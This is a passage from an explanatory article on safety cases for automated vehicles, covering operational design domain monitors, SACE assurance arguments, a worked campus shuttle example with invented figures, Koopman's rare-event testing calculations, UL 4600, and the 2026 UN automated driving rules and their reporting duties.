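Stopping can be unsafe in a fast motorway lane, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. An air taxi cannot simply stop, since hovering uses energy and the nearest landing pad may be occupied. The safety case therefore has to justify where and for how long a vehicle stops. A car approaching a flooded road might do better to turn into a dry side street or pull over to the kerb, but these options need planning before it reaches the water, while it still has room to turn.

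With enough warning, an operator can avoid the problem by keeping its cars off the road. Five days later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. because of forecast rain and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). An early pause gives cars time to finish their trips and return to a depot while the streets are still passable.

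### How cautious a monitor should be

A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but leaves less time to act. Suppose a car can recognise deep water from 60 metres away and can brake at 3 metres per second squared on a wet road. At 40 mph, it needs about 53 metres to stop, which leaves the monitor 0.4 seconds, or about four images at ten a second. At 30 mph, the car needs only 30 metres, and the monitor has 2.2 seconds, or 22 images. A lower speed limit in heavy rain can therefore reduce late detections without making the monitor react to every puddle.

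The monitor's best setting also depends on how safely the car can stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet makes 10,000 trips in stormy weather and 20 of them encounter a flooded road. A cautious monitor detects 95% of the floods but also stops the car on 2% of the other trips. A relaxed one detects 80% and stops the car on 0.2% of the other trips. Driving into a flood injures someone one time in 20, stopping in a traffic lane one time in 1,000, and stopping at the kerb one time in 10,000.

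| Monitor | Floods missed | Stops, including false alarms | Expected injuries if cars stop in the lane | Expected injuries if cars stop at the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 219 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Relaxed | 4 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

If the cars stop in the lane, the relaxed monitor is slightly safer, even though it misses four times as many floods. If they can reach the kerb, the cautious monitor is nearly three times as safe. Developers should therefore know what the vehicle will do after an alarm before they set the monitor's threshold.

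Sudden weather creates a similar choice for the whole fleet. If only one forecast storm in five floods the streets, a company that pauses for every forecast will shut down five times to avoid one flood. Waiting until the first street floods would preserve more service, but cars already on the road would then have to find their way out. The company could stop accepting new trips when a storm approaches and suspend the service if rainfall reaches a threshold set below the ODD's limit. The margin between the threshold and the limit must be based on how fast local streets flood and how long trips take. For example, a ten-minute flood warning is too short for a car that needs 25 minutes to finish a trip and return to its depot.

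## What the assurance argument must show

Pausing a fleet before a storm is one of many safeguards, and an assurance argument has to connect them all. Developers can use SACE's pattern to do this.

### SACE's top-level argument

The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues support it with the two claims described earlier, one about safety inside the operating context and the other about safety outside it. Operation outside the context includes planned periods when a human drives, as well as accidental departures.

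Inside the context, each claim rests on the next:

1. The system is sufficiently safe if its developers have reduced the risk from every hazardous scenario far enough.
2. They have done this if the system follows its safe operating concept, a set of requirements for how the whole machine must behave. One such requirement for a car is to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if it brakes suddenly.
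3. The system follows that concept if every layer of the design, from the whole vehicle down to single components, meets the requirements it inherits from the layer above, and if developers have dealt with any new dangers that the design itself creates.

Test results enter only at the end of this chain.

SACE makes the large assumption that developers already have a definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that asked whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. A developer could therefore build a sound argument for a level of risk that most respondents did not choose.

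The top claim also covers the system's whole life, but the activities in the SACE guidance end before the system enters service. An argument completed on launch day supports the claim for the software, roads and people as they are that day, and later changes need new evidence.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) would go further than SACE and remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. They reason that an autonomous vehicle must keep itself within its limits because it has no operator to do so. SACE keeps the phrase but adds the claim about operation outside the context. Under either approach, developers cannot leave snow out of the argument just because the ODD excludes it.

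### Why the context needs its own evidence

In a safety case, engineers can attach a description of the surroundings to a claim, and reviewers may accept the description without further proof. This can reward omissions, because a shorter description makes the claim easier to argue. If the developers of the campus shuttle forget that students ride electric scooters, their list of hazardous scenarios will omit scooters and nobody will write a test for them. The developers can then truthfully claim to have dealt with everything on the list.

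Hawkins and colleagues therefore mark the context with an "assurance claim point", a small black square in the diagram which means that this element needs a supporting argument. Across the whole safety case, the context adds these obligations:

- The domain description must include every element that could affect safety.
- It must describe each element in enough detail.
- Developers must have identified the relevant operating scenarios.
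- They must have analysed the system's interactions and decisions in those scenarios.
- People must be able to do what the design expects of them.
- The system must stay safe when it leaves the context.

How much detail the domain description needs depends on the system's design. Osborne and Hawkins advise developers to start with broad terms and add detail only when the safety analysis shows it is needed. "Moisture" may be enough at first, because nobody can tell whether rain, a wet floor or a fogged lens matters most until the developers have chosen the tyres and cameras. An adequate description can become inadequate if the developers later change the camera.

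None of SACE's top-level claims concerns people, so the human role is easy to overlook. Operators may react slowly, stop paying attention or lose practice, as described earlier. Hawkins and colleagues warn that they may also override a system that was behaving safely, or be unsure who is in control. A developer whose design depends on an operator should make a separate claim about each of these problems and support it with its own evidence.

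### What test accuracy leaves out

Suppose the shuttle's developers showed only that its detector finds 99.9% of the people in a large set of test images. This is useful evidence about one component, but it does not show that the images resemble the campus, that the software reacts correctly to what the detector finds, that the shuttle can brake in time, or that anyone responds when the shuttle requests help.

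Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. A better detection score would not have prevented the crash, because the robotaxi had already detected both halves of the bus. Its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear one.

A test score alone is not enough to support the assurance argument. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to justify how well their tests cover the safety requirements, the domain's features and combinations of those features, the operating scenarios, and rare events with serious consequences. Developers must also show that the test environment represents the real one.

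### A sample argument for the campus shuttle

This short argument uses the shuttle's ODD from the earlier example. The other figures and the evidence are invented.

| Claim | Context and assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle is sufficiently safe on the campus | At most one injury per million kilometres, a limit the university has accepted | Claims 2 to 7 |
| 2. The ODD covers everything on the campus that affects safety | The mapped route and the timetable | A year of weather records, four weeks of video, a review by grounds staff |
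| 3. The developers have found the hazardous scenarios | The ODD from claim 2 | Analysis of every decision, simulations, an independent review |
| 4. The shuttle stops in time for a person 11 metres ahead | Speed, rain and slope within the ODD; cameras that work equally well in all daylight | Braking tests on wet and dry slopes, detection tests on the route |
| 5. The shuttle does not drift onto the footpath | Cameras that work equally well in all daylight | Recorded positions from 500 trips |
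| 6. A dispatcher answers a call within 30 seconds | One dispatcher on duty for five shuttles | Timed drills, including five calls at once |
| 7. The shuttle notices when it reaches a limit of the ODD and stops where it blocks nobody | The limits listed in the ODD | Tests at each limit, a map of stopping places |

The 11 metres in claim 4 leave little margin. Suppose the shuttle takes half a second to react and slows by 3 metres per second every second on a dry, level road. A 6% downhill slope reduces that deceleration by about 0.6, so the shuttle needs 9.2 metres to stop from 20 km/h. If rain halves the grip, it needs 10.3 metres to stop from 14 km/h on the same slope. The lower speed limit in rain keeps the braking distance about the same on level ground but not on a hill, so the braking tests have to include wet slopes.

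### Removing one assumption

Claims 4 and 5 assume that the cameras work equally well in all daylight. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle whose cameras work poorly in bright sunlight at a low angle to the road, so that it might drive too close to the footpath. If the campus shuttle has the same weakness, the assumption is false on clear mornings and late afternoons, when its ODD allows it to run. Most of the argument then fails for those hours:

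- **Claim 4 fails.** If glare shortens the detection range to 6 metres, a shuttle going downhill at 20 km/h will still be moving at about 14 km/h when it reaches the person. The braking tests remain valid, but the detection tests do not apply if the developers ran them around midday.
- **Claim 5 fails** because the shuttle may not detect the kerb.
- **Claim 2 fails** because the ODD lists daylight but not the angle of the sun.
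- **Claim 3 fails** because the analysts worked from that ODD and considered no scenario with glare.
- **Claim 7 fails in part.** The shuttle still recognises heavy rain or a lost link, but it monitors no limit on glare and keeps driving.
- **Claim 6 survives** but does not help, since a shuttle that registers no problem does not call the dispatcher.

Claim 1 is therefore unsupported whenever the sun is low. If the detector's test images also came from the middle of the day, its score would still be 99.9%.

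The shuttle can predict the sun's position from the date and time, so the developers could add a speed limit for when the sun is low. In SACE, such a temporary restriction is called a reduced operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues apply this idea to a shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors and carries its passengers slowly to a safe place. Osborne and Hawkins extended the idea from faults in the machine to changes in its surroundings, which would include glare.

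With a detection range of 6 metres, the campus shuttle can stop in time on the steepest permitted slope from 15 km/h on a dry road and about 10 km/h on a wet one. These speed limits restore claim 4 but not claim 5, because a slow shuttle can still drift onto the footpath. To restore claim 5, the developers must either add another way to detect the kerb, such as lidar, or suspend the service at those hours.

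### Scenarios nobody has listed

Someone who read the camera's specification could have found the glare problem. The main objection to such arguments is that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment, so reviewers can never be sure of claims 2 and 3. Ed Olson, chief executive of the vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball down the street (Tech Brew, 2026).

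Hawkins and colleagues accept the objection and illustrate it with a diagram. A large area represents all possible real-world scenarios, and a smaller area inside it represents the known ones. The boundary of the ODM encloses part of both. Inside that boundary, a red area represents scenarios that the system may encounter but that nobody has identified. Developers should make the red area as small as possible.

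ISO 21448 has a matching division, but it also separates hazardous scenarios from harmless ones. Koopman and Widen explain that developers using the standard try to reduce the unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a more useful target than the whole red area, since many unknown scenarios do no harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) likewise notes that a rare case is not always a difficult one. But it also identifies a problem with the target, because developers using ISO 21448 must determine how much rare cases add to the risk, even though they cannot anticipate every such case in an open domain.

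A safety requirement can cover scenarios nobody has imagined. Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian. It stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company portrayed this as a freak event that it could not have foreseen, but its engineers did not need to foresee the whole sequence. A rule that the vehicle must not move after hitting someone until it has located that person would have prevented the dragging, if the vehicle had followed it.

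*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes another answer, a "coverage argument" in which developers show that nearly all safety-relevant cases are known or very similar to known ones. Errors on the remaining cases would then hardly affect safety.

"Similar" is difficult to define. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a movable pole. The images may be almost identical, but a car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, while it should wait for the worker to turn the sign. In a coverage argument based on how images look, the two scenes would count as one case.

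### Koopman's argument about rare events

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two hypothetical cases to explain why driving until surprises appear and then fixing them may fail. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and completes a billion miles of testing.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
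| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds that appear during testing | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the developers fix every kind they saw | Much longer, since few kinds are left | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, the developers fix about a thousand problems but make the vehicle only 1% safer. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, which means that very many rare events together make up a large share of the total.

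Developers can roughly tell which case they are in by counting repeated surprises while the software stays the same. With 100 kinds, almost every surprise in a billion miles would have a match, while with 100,000 kinds, about 99% would be the only one of their kind. The share of surprises that have occurred only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. If that share remains high after a long test, more testing of the same sort will not help much.

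Koopman's figures are illustrative, and the 2018 slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The newer essay claims more confidently that there are too many rare cases to catch, but it doesn't count how often cases repeat. The better reason to take the second case seriously is that ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Any decent set of training images will include a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, but the combination of the three is unusual.

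The assurance argument must address whether the risk from unhandled rare cases is acceptable, and developers can use a calculation to assess this. Koopman does not conclude that vehicles need to handle every rare case.

### How much event-free driving is enough

Suppose that harmful events occur independently at an average rate of *λ* per mile. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, give the probability of completing *t* miles without one as

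*R*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*).

To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*, developers have to drive far enough that a vehicle with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. This requires

*t* ≥ ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

To demonstrate a given average distance between events, developers must therefore record three times that distance without an event. Koopman and Wagner estimated that New York's taxis had one crash with a death or serious injury every 134 million miles. RAND, an American research organisation, gives 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for all US traffic in 2013.

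| Rate to demonstrate | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| One critical taxi crash per 134 million miles | 400 million |
| One event per 100 billion miles, as in Koopman's second case | 300 billion |

If one event happens during the test, the multiple rises from 3 to about 4.7.

The developers would need three million injury-free kilometres to show that the campus shuttle meets its limit of one injury per million kilometres. Five shuttles that each drive 100 kilometres a day for 300 days a year would take 20 years to cover that distance. One injury-free year covers 150,000 kilometres and shows only that injuries are rarer than one every 50,000 kilometres, a rate 20 times the limit. The developers therefore cannot support claim 1 with an injury-free record alone and need the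 rest of the argument as well.

The calculation also assumes that future driving will resemble the test. A software update or a new route can make earlier kilometres invalid as evidence, and a year of ordinary driving provides little evidence of how the system would perform in an earthquake. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman on what happens when every traffic light in a city fails. If 98% of a company's vehicles respond correctly, a fleet of 1,000 will still have 20 in trouble at the same time. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers would react in different ways.

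### Narrower domains and resilience

Since testing alone cannot eliminate unknown hazards, developers can reduce the number a vehicle meets by narrowing its operational design domain. If a narrower domain excluded 90% of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second case, the average distance between surprises would immediately rise from one million to ten million miles. A billion miles of testing and repairs increased that distance by only 1%.

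This works only if restricting the domain actually prevents surprises. A fence and a locked gate will keep most horses off the shuttle's route, but listing horses as excluded from the ODD will not. Even a well-controlled site leaves some unknowns. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that vehicles must cope with untested conditions even in simple environments, because there is no driver to handle them.

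Resilience limits the harm when surprises occur. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, standing on its hind legs. This looked odd, so Koopman slowed down, then realised the dog was straining against a leash that was hard to see. A driver who carried on between the two would have hit the leash. Koopman only needed to notice that something was wrong and gain time, not to have met this situation before.

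*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that autonomous vehicles need a way to detect surprises, but this is difficult because a trained model is often confident when it should not be. Koopman describes an alternative, the "doer/checker" design, that does not rely on the model's confidence. Complex software proposes what the vehicle should do, and a simpler program, which engineers can verify by conventional means, blocks unsafe actions. A checker that stops the shuttle for any solid object in its path would protect the pedestrian with the disco ball, however the model classified the image. But it would not recognise wet concrete as a danger, and it might ignore the thin plastic tape around an emergency scene. Koopman and Widen report that robotaxis have driven into both.

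A second detector can also help, provided it fails in different circumstances. Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components have the same weaknesses. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the other, both will miss the same person about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

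Robotaxi companies also use remote assistants to deal with surprises. Koopman argues that this is safe only if the car detects when it needs help, the assistant understands the situation and has the time and control to resolve it, and the company keeps dangerous mistakes by assistants rare. The first condition is the hardest to meet because the car struggles to detect surprises by itself.

### Field data and staged release

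Developers will still discover some hazards only in service. UL 4600, a safety-case standard for autonomous vehicles, requires them to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a weakness in the argument before anyone gets hurt. For the campus shuttle, one indicator might be how often it passes within half a metre of a person. If five shuttles cover 3,000 kilometres in six days without such an event, they can show that close passes are rarer than one per 1,000 kilometres.

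This is much faster than waiting for injuries, but it provides little information about hazards that give no warning. A shuttle that never passes close to pedestrians could still trap a passenger's hand in a door. Repairs based on field data may also fail, as Waymo's repeated violations around school buses suggest. Koopman speculates that this is a particular problem for end-to-end systems, in which one trained model turns sensor data into driving commands, because developers cannot easily tell which new training data will correct an unwanted behavior.

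A staged release limits how many people an unknown hazard can harm before the developers find it. Suppose the campus service has completed its first year without an injury and the university wants to expand from five shuttles to 50. The larger fleet would drive 1.5 million kilometres a year. The first year ruled out only rates above one injury per 50,000 kilometres, so the larger fleet could still cause as many as 30 injuries in its first year. With six shuttles, the limit would be fewer than four. These are upper limits, and the rest of the safety case may give good reason to expect far fewer injuries.

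Staging does not make the first vehicles safer, so other measures must still protect the passengers and pedestrians who encounter them. An attendant on board can provide some protection, but any errors the attendant corrects must count against the shuttle. Otherwise, a clean record may show only that the attendant was alert, and the developers would learn about the shuttle's errors after the attendant had left.

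### What UL 4600 adds

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) first published UL 4600 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 gives long lists of topics that developers should consider under each requirement, whereas SACE provides a pattern of claims. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that these topics range from mandatory to recommended.

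The lists can prompt a team to consider something it would have forgotten, which directly helps with claims 2 and 3 in the shuttle's argument, but they do not ensure completeness. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add topics of their own. The standard also applies to places with very little structure. One of its examples, in the text published by GlobalSpec, is the first car to park in an open field with cows, hay bales and no marked spaces.

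An assessment under UL 4600 includes infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety, so it would cover the shuttle's link to its control room. The standard does not cover a human driver's vigilance or ability to take over, so the developers of a level 3 car would need other guidance for the part of their argument that depends on the driver.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. As Koopman and Widen point out, whoever writes a safety case under UL 4600 alone decides what "safe" means. One shuttle company could choose a limit of one injury per million kilometres and another a limit ten times higher, and both could conform. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which covers design and testing and adds risk criteria and measures for validation.

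## Approval, new locations and changes after deployment

Following UL 4600 or SACE is voluntary, but in many countries a company will soon need a government authority to accept its safety case before it can sell an automated vehicle. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

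### Two versions of the same rules

The World Forum adopted the rules in two versions because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a non-binding template under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start the process of adopting all or part of the GTR, and a member that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

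The June vote was enough to establish the GTR, but UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the parties have six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprinted UN News article, gave a date about a month after the vote, which does not allow for the objection period.

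China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulation documents. China's representative had told UN colleagues in January that its rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detail. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May, and NHTSA is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027.

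### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules cover features at level 3 and above, which must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. According to AAMVA (2026), which represents North American motor vehicle authorities, the manufacturer must describe each feature's ODD, including geographic boundaries, road types, weather, lighting and traffic density.

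For features that rely on a user who can take over, NHTSA's January draft required the system to check continuously that the user is awake and correctly seated. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while the system is driving.

The safety case for each feature must contain claims, arguments and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An authority or a designated assessor reviews it, and each country can decide whether to run its own tests. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which sets out who in the company is responsible for safety and how staff find and deal with hazards throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors check this system separately, because a convincing safety case for the current software does not show that the company will handle later updates properly.

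Some requirements concern driving behaviour directly. The January draft, for example, required a vehicle to stay stopped after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. This is similar to the rule that could have prevented the dragging crash described earlier.

### The designed domain and the actual place

An authority reviews a safety case that covers the ODD, but pedestrians and passengers encounter the vehicle in the target operational domain, the actual place of deployment. Developers can compare the two row by row to find conditions that the ODD excludes, such as a roundabout on a new route. This comparison will not reveal differences in anything the ODD does not describe, such as traffic law.

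Suppose the university opens a second campus in another country and wants to run the same shuttle there. The developers change the zone in the ODD to "any mapped campus", and the new campus matches every other row. At the first campus, a driver entering a T-junction from the side road must give way to traffic on the through road. At the second, a vehicle from the right has priority at every unsigned junction, even if it comes from the side road.

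The shuttle and a car from the right both approach such a junction at 20 km/h and would reach the same point at the same time. The shuttle's software predicts that the car will give way. If the car can slow by 3 metres per second each second, it needs 5.1 metres to stop, so it could still give way until it is closer than that. By then the shuttle is also 5.1 metres from the crossing point, but it needs 7.9 metres to stop, including its half-second reaction time. It reaches the crossing point at about 15 km/h and hits the car.

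The shuttle's sensors and brakes worked, and every ODD check passed. The mistake is in the safety case, whose list of hazardous scenarios omits a car that comes from the right and has priority. The developers need to add that scenario, require the shuttle to give way and test that it does, but they don't need to change the ODD.

Local habits can cause similar problems even where the law is the same. If students at the second campus step out in front of vehicles ten times as often, the shuttle must be one-tenth as likely to hit someone each time to keep the number of injuries the same.

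### When a new area changes the ODD

Experts writing guidance on the UN rules disagreed about this problem in 2026. An early draft discussed new areas with "no new behaviours or traffic flows". WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, objected in April that the sentence was factually incorrect because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). WMG wanted the sentence to refer to traffic density and types of road user, which an ODD can list, and the guidance to mention behaviour alongside traffic law.

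The passage remained in square brackets, which UN drafters use for text they have not agreed on. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposal, posted in July, to remove the brackets. The first two rows of this table follow that proposal. The third is an inference from how a safety case depends on its ODD.

| New area | ODD | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions within the ODD, with familiar law and behaviour | May stay the same, if the developers have considered the new area's conditions | May stay the same |
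| Conditions within the ODD, but different law or behaviour | May stay the same | Needs an amendment |
| Conditions outside the ODD, such as trams | Needs a change | Needs an amendment |

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the working party on automated vehicles submitted the final guidance, dated 13 November, to the World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November. The guidance helps authorities interpret the rules consistently. Under an earlier proposal about its scope, the guidance would add no requirements and its examples would not be compulsory, so authorities would still have to judge each safety case on its merits.

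WMG was right to separate behaviour from the ODD, because a vehicle can measure rain or recognise a tram but cannot sense the local rules of priority. However, this separation means that an ODD monitor will not stop a vehicle from entering a place with unfamiliar laws. The company needs another safeguard, such as a map of the areas where it has shown that the vehicle can obey the law.

The proposal is harder to apply when a company writes geography into its ODD. The campus shuttle's original ODD covered one mapped campus, so adding a street outside it would change the ODD. If the ODD covered "any mapped campus", the shuttle could move to a mapped campus abroad without changing it. Two companies could therefore make the same move and face different procedures. The UK pointed out in October that the rules use "area of operation" without defining it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

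Changing an ODD could require a new approval, which matters commercially. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, asks for a procedure that allows small adjustments without full recertification. Such a procedure could tempt companies to write a broad ODD at the start and avoid later changes. The Alliance argues that a loosely defined ODD gives a manufacturer more to validate, but this would discourage broad ODDs only if authorities demand evidence for the whole domain.

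The proposal also sets no threshold for "different" behaviour, although habits vary even between neighbourhoods. Developers could run the vehicle in the new area with an attendant on board and measure, for instance, how large a gap drivers leave when they pull out. If the results fall outside the range they tested, they should amend the safety case.

Another question is which authority will judge the amendment. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements would apply to an authority that receives an approval from abroad. The UK's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The granting authority could therefore have to judge whether a vehicle can follow another country's traffic law. AAMVA wants local authorities to be able to tell operators about school zones, construction zones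 and temporary restrictions. It also recommends that companies start in controlled, well-mapped places and expand as safety data accumulate.

### Operation outside the ODD

The guidance also covers vehicles that leave their ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes compromise wording that replaces "the ADS" with "an ADS feature" and "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The first change matters for a car with separate features for motorways and towns, which may leave one feature's ODD and enter the other's when it takes an exit. The second change avoids implying that someone broke a rule when, for example, hail began without warning.

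According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed in April that any feature that leaves its ODD must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. The draft had allowed a lower standard for features that do not rely on a user to take over. The correction makes sense, because a car stopped in a bad place is harder to move when nobody is inside. But in October the UK still listed open questions about how to define a minimal risk condition and what a vehicle must do after reaching one.

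### From a field report to the safety case

Manufacturers must monitor vehicles in service and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer group, describes three reporting duties in the draft: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

These reports should lead developers to correct whatever part of the safety case was wrong. For the campus shuttle, some invented reports might lead to these changes:

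| Report | What was wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle braked late for an electric scooter | The ODD omitted a type of road user | Add scooters and repeat the analysis, or keep them off the route |
| It skidded ten minutes after the rain stopped | The speed limit depended on rain, not on the road surface | Make the limit depend on a wet surface |
| It failed to give way to a car from the right | The hazard list omitted a scenario | Add the scenario and a requirement to give way |
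| People stepped out more often than expected | The exposure rating was too low | Revise the rating and the tolerable error rate |
| It kept driving in heavy rain | The monitor missed a correct limit | Repair the monitor |

Only the first two reports require a change to the ODD. If the developers responded to every report by narrowing the domain, they could keep excluding heavy rain without repairing the monitor that failed to detect it. Narrowing the domain can still be a useful interim measure, as it was for Waymo after one of its cars entered a flood.

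Each correction also affects other parts of the argument. After adding scooters, the developers need images of scooters, a miss rate for them and a new braking test if scooters approach faster than bicycles. In October the European Commission proposed explicitly linking field findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval, so the adopted rules probably did not already make these links clear.

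Consumer Reports wants each report to state whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether it asked a user to take over, whether it moved to a minimal risk condition and whether a remote assistant was involved. These details would help developers decide which correction to make. The group also wants companies to report miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates. A company with 4 crashes in 2 million miles has 2 crashes per million miles, while a company with 12 crashes in 30 million miles has 0.4.

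The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft's reporting thresholds are too low. An injury counts if it needs "medical attention", which the Alliance says could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy. A crash can also count if the vehicle is towed, although minor damage to a sensor can be enough to make an automated car undrivable. Reporting so many minor crashes could make serious ones harder to find, but a minor crash can still reveal a missing scenario. Companies could analyse every crash and send authorities only a summary of the minor ones.

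The European Commission has also presented research on safety performance indicators, the early warning signs that UL 4600 requires developers to track. The research used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of human drivers. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with about 83% for a measure based on the time left before a collision. These measures could help find events worth examining, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most warnings would probably be false alarms. Automated vehicles may also follow other vehicles at different distances than human drivers do.

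### Why the rules do not rely on a fixed test

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. One reason is the variety of vehicles, since a test that suits a motorway truck would show little about a campus shuttle. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir welcomes rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use, and expects them to reduce the differences between countries that have caused extra work for developers.

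A fixed test can also cover only a few of the possible combinations of conditions, and a manufacturer that knows which ones the examiner will use can train its model on them. A human driving test has the same limitation, but a person who handles one junction well can usually handle a similar one, and this is less reliably true of a trained model.

The approach's main weakness is its vague standard of a "competent and careful" driver. The Alliance supports adopting the GTR, but says that nobody can yet measure whether a system meets this standard. It also complains that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many are enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance lets manufacturers choose and explain their own method of comparison. It takes account of national differences and does not presume that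 any one method is better. One company could therefore use crash statistics and another a computer model of an ideal driver, and an authority would struggle to compare them.

The Alliance also says the draft's rule that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" is unachievable, because another road user may act unpredictably or something may block a sensor. This partly misreads the rule, since a car can be in a collision it did not cause. But many crashes have several causes, and the rule does not specify how much an automated car must contribute to a crash to have caused it.

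Consumer Reports accepts the safety-case approach but fears it could become a "documentation exercise". The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly investigates after vehicles are on the road. The group wants independent assessment and a measurable benchmark. AAMVA also wants independent review, along with public summaries of safety cases.

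The Alliance replies that NHTSA has no legal power to approve safety cases in advance, and that no country has the technical capacity to assess them as deeply as the draft requires. If the second claim is true, it also casts doubt on approvals in Europe and Japan. A weak review could give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

Authorities can use both a safety case and fixed tests. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test could quickly expose a poor detector, although a pass would not show that the whole vehicle is safe. The UN rules allow for it, since countries can run their own confirmatory tests.

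### What the UN left for later

The drafting group postponed several subjects, including remote assistance, connectivity and a common taxonomy for describing ODDs, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Without a common taxonomy, one manufacturer may write "rain" and another "rain below 2.5 mm/h", which makes it harder for an authority to compare their vehicles. ISO 34503 already provides a taxonomy, and the Alliance sees no clear benefit in requiring more detail than that standard does.

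In October, the UK suggested that countries first agree on four categories of remote assistance: disabling a feature, observing a fleet, giving a vehicle information and driving it. They might then add requirements for what a vehicle does when expected help does not arrive, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

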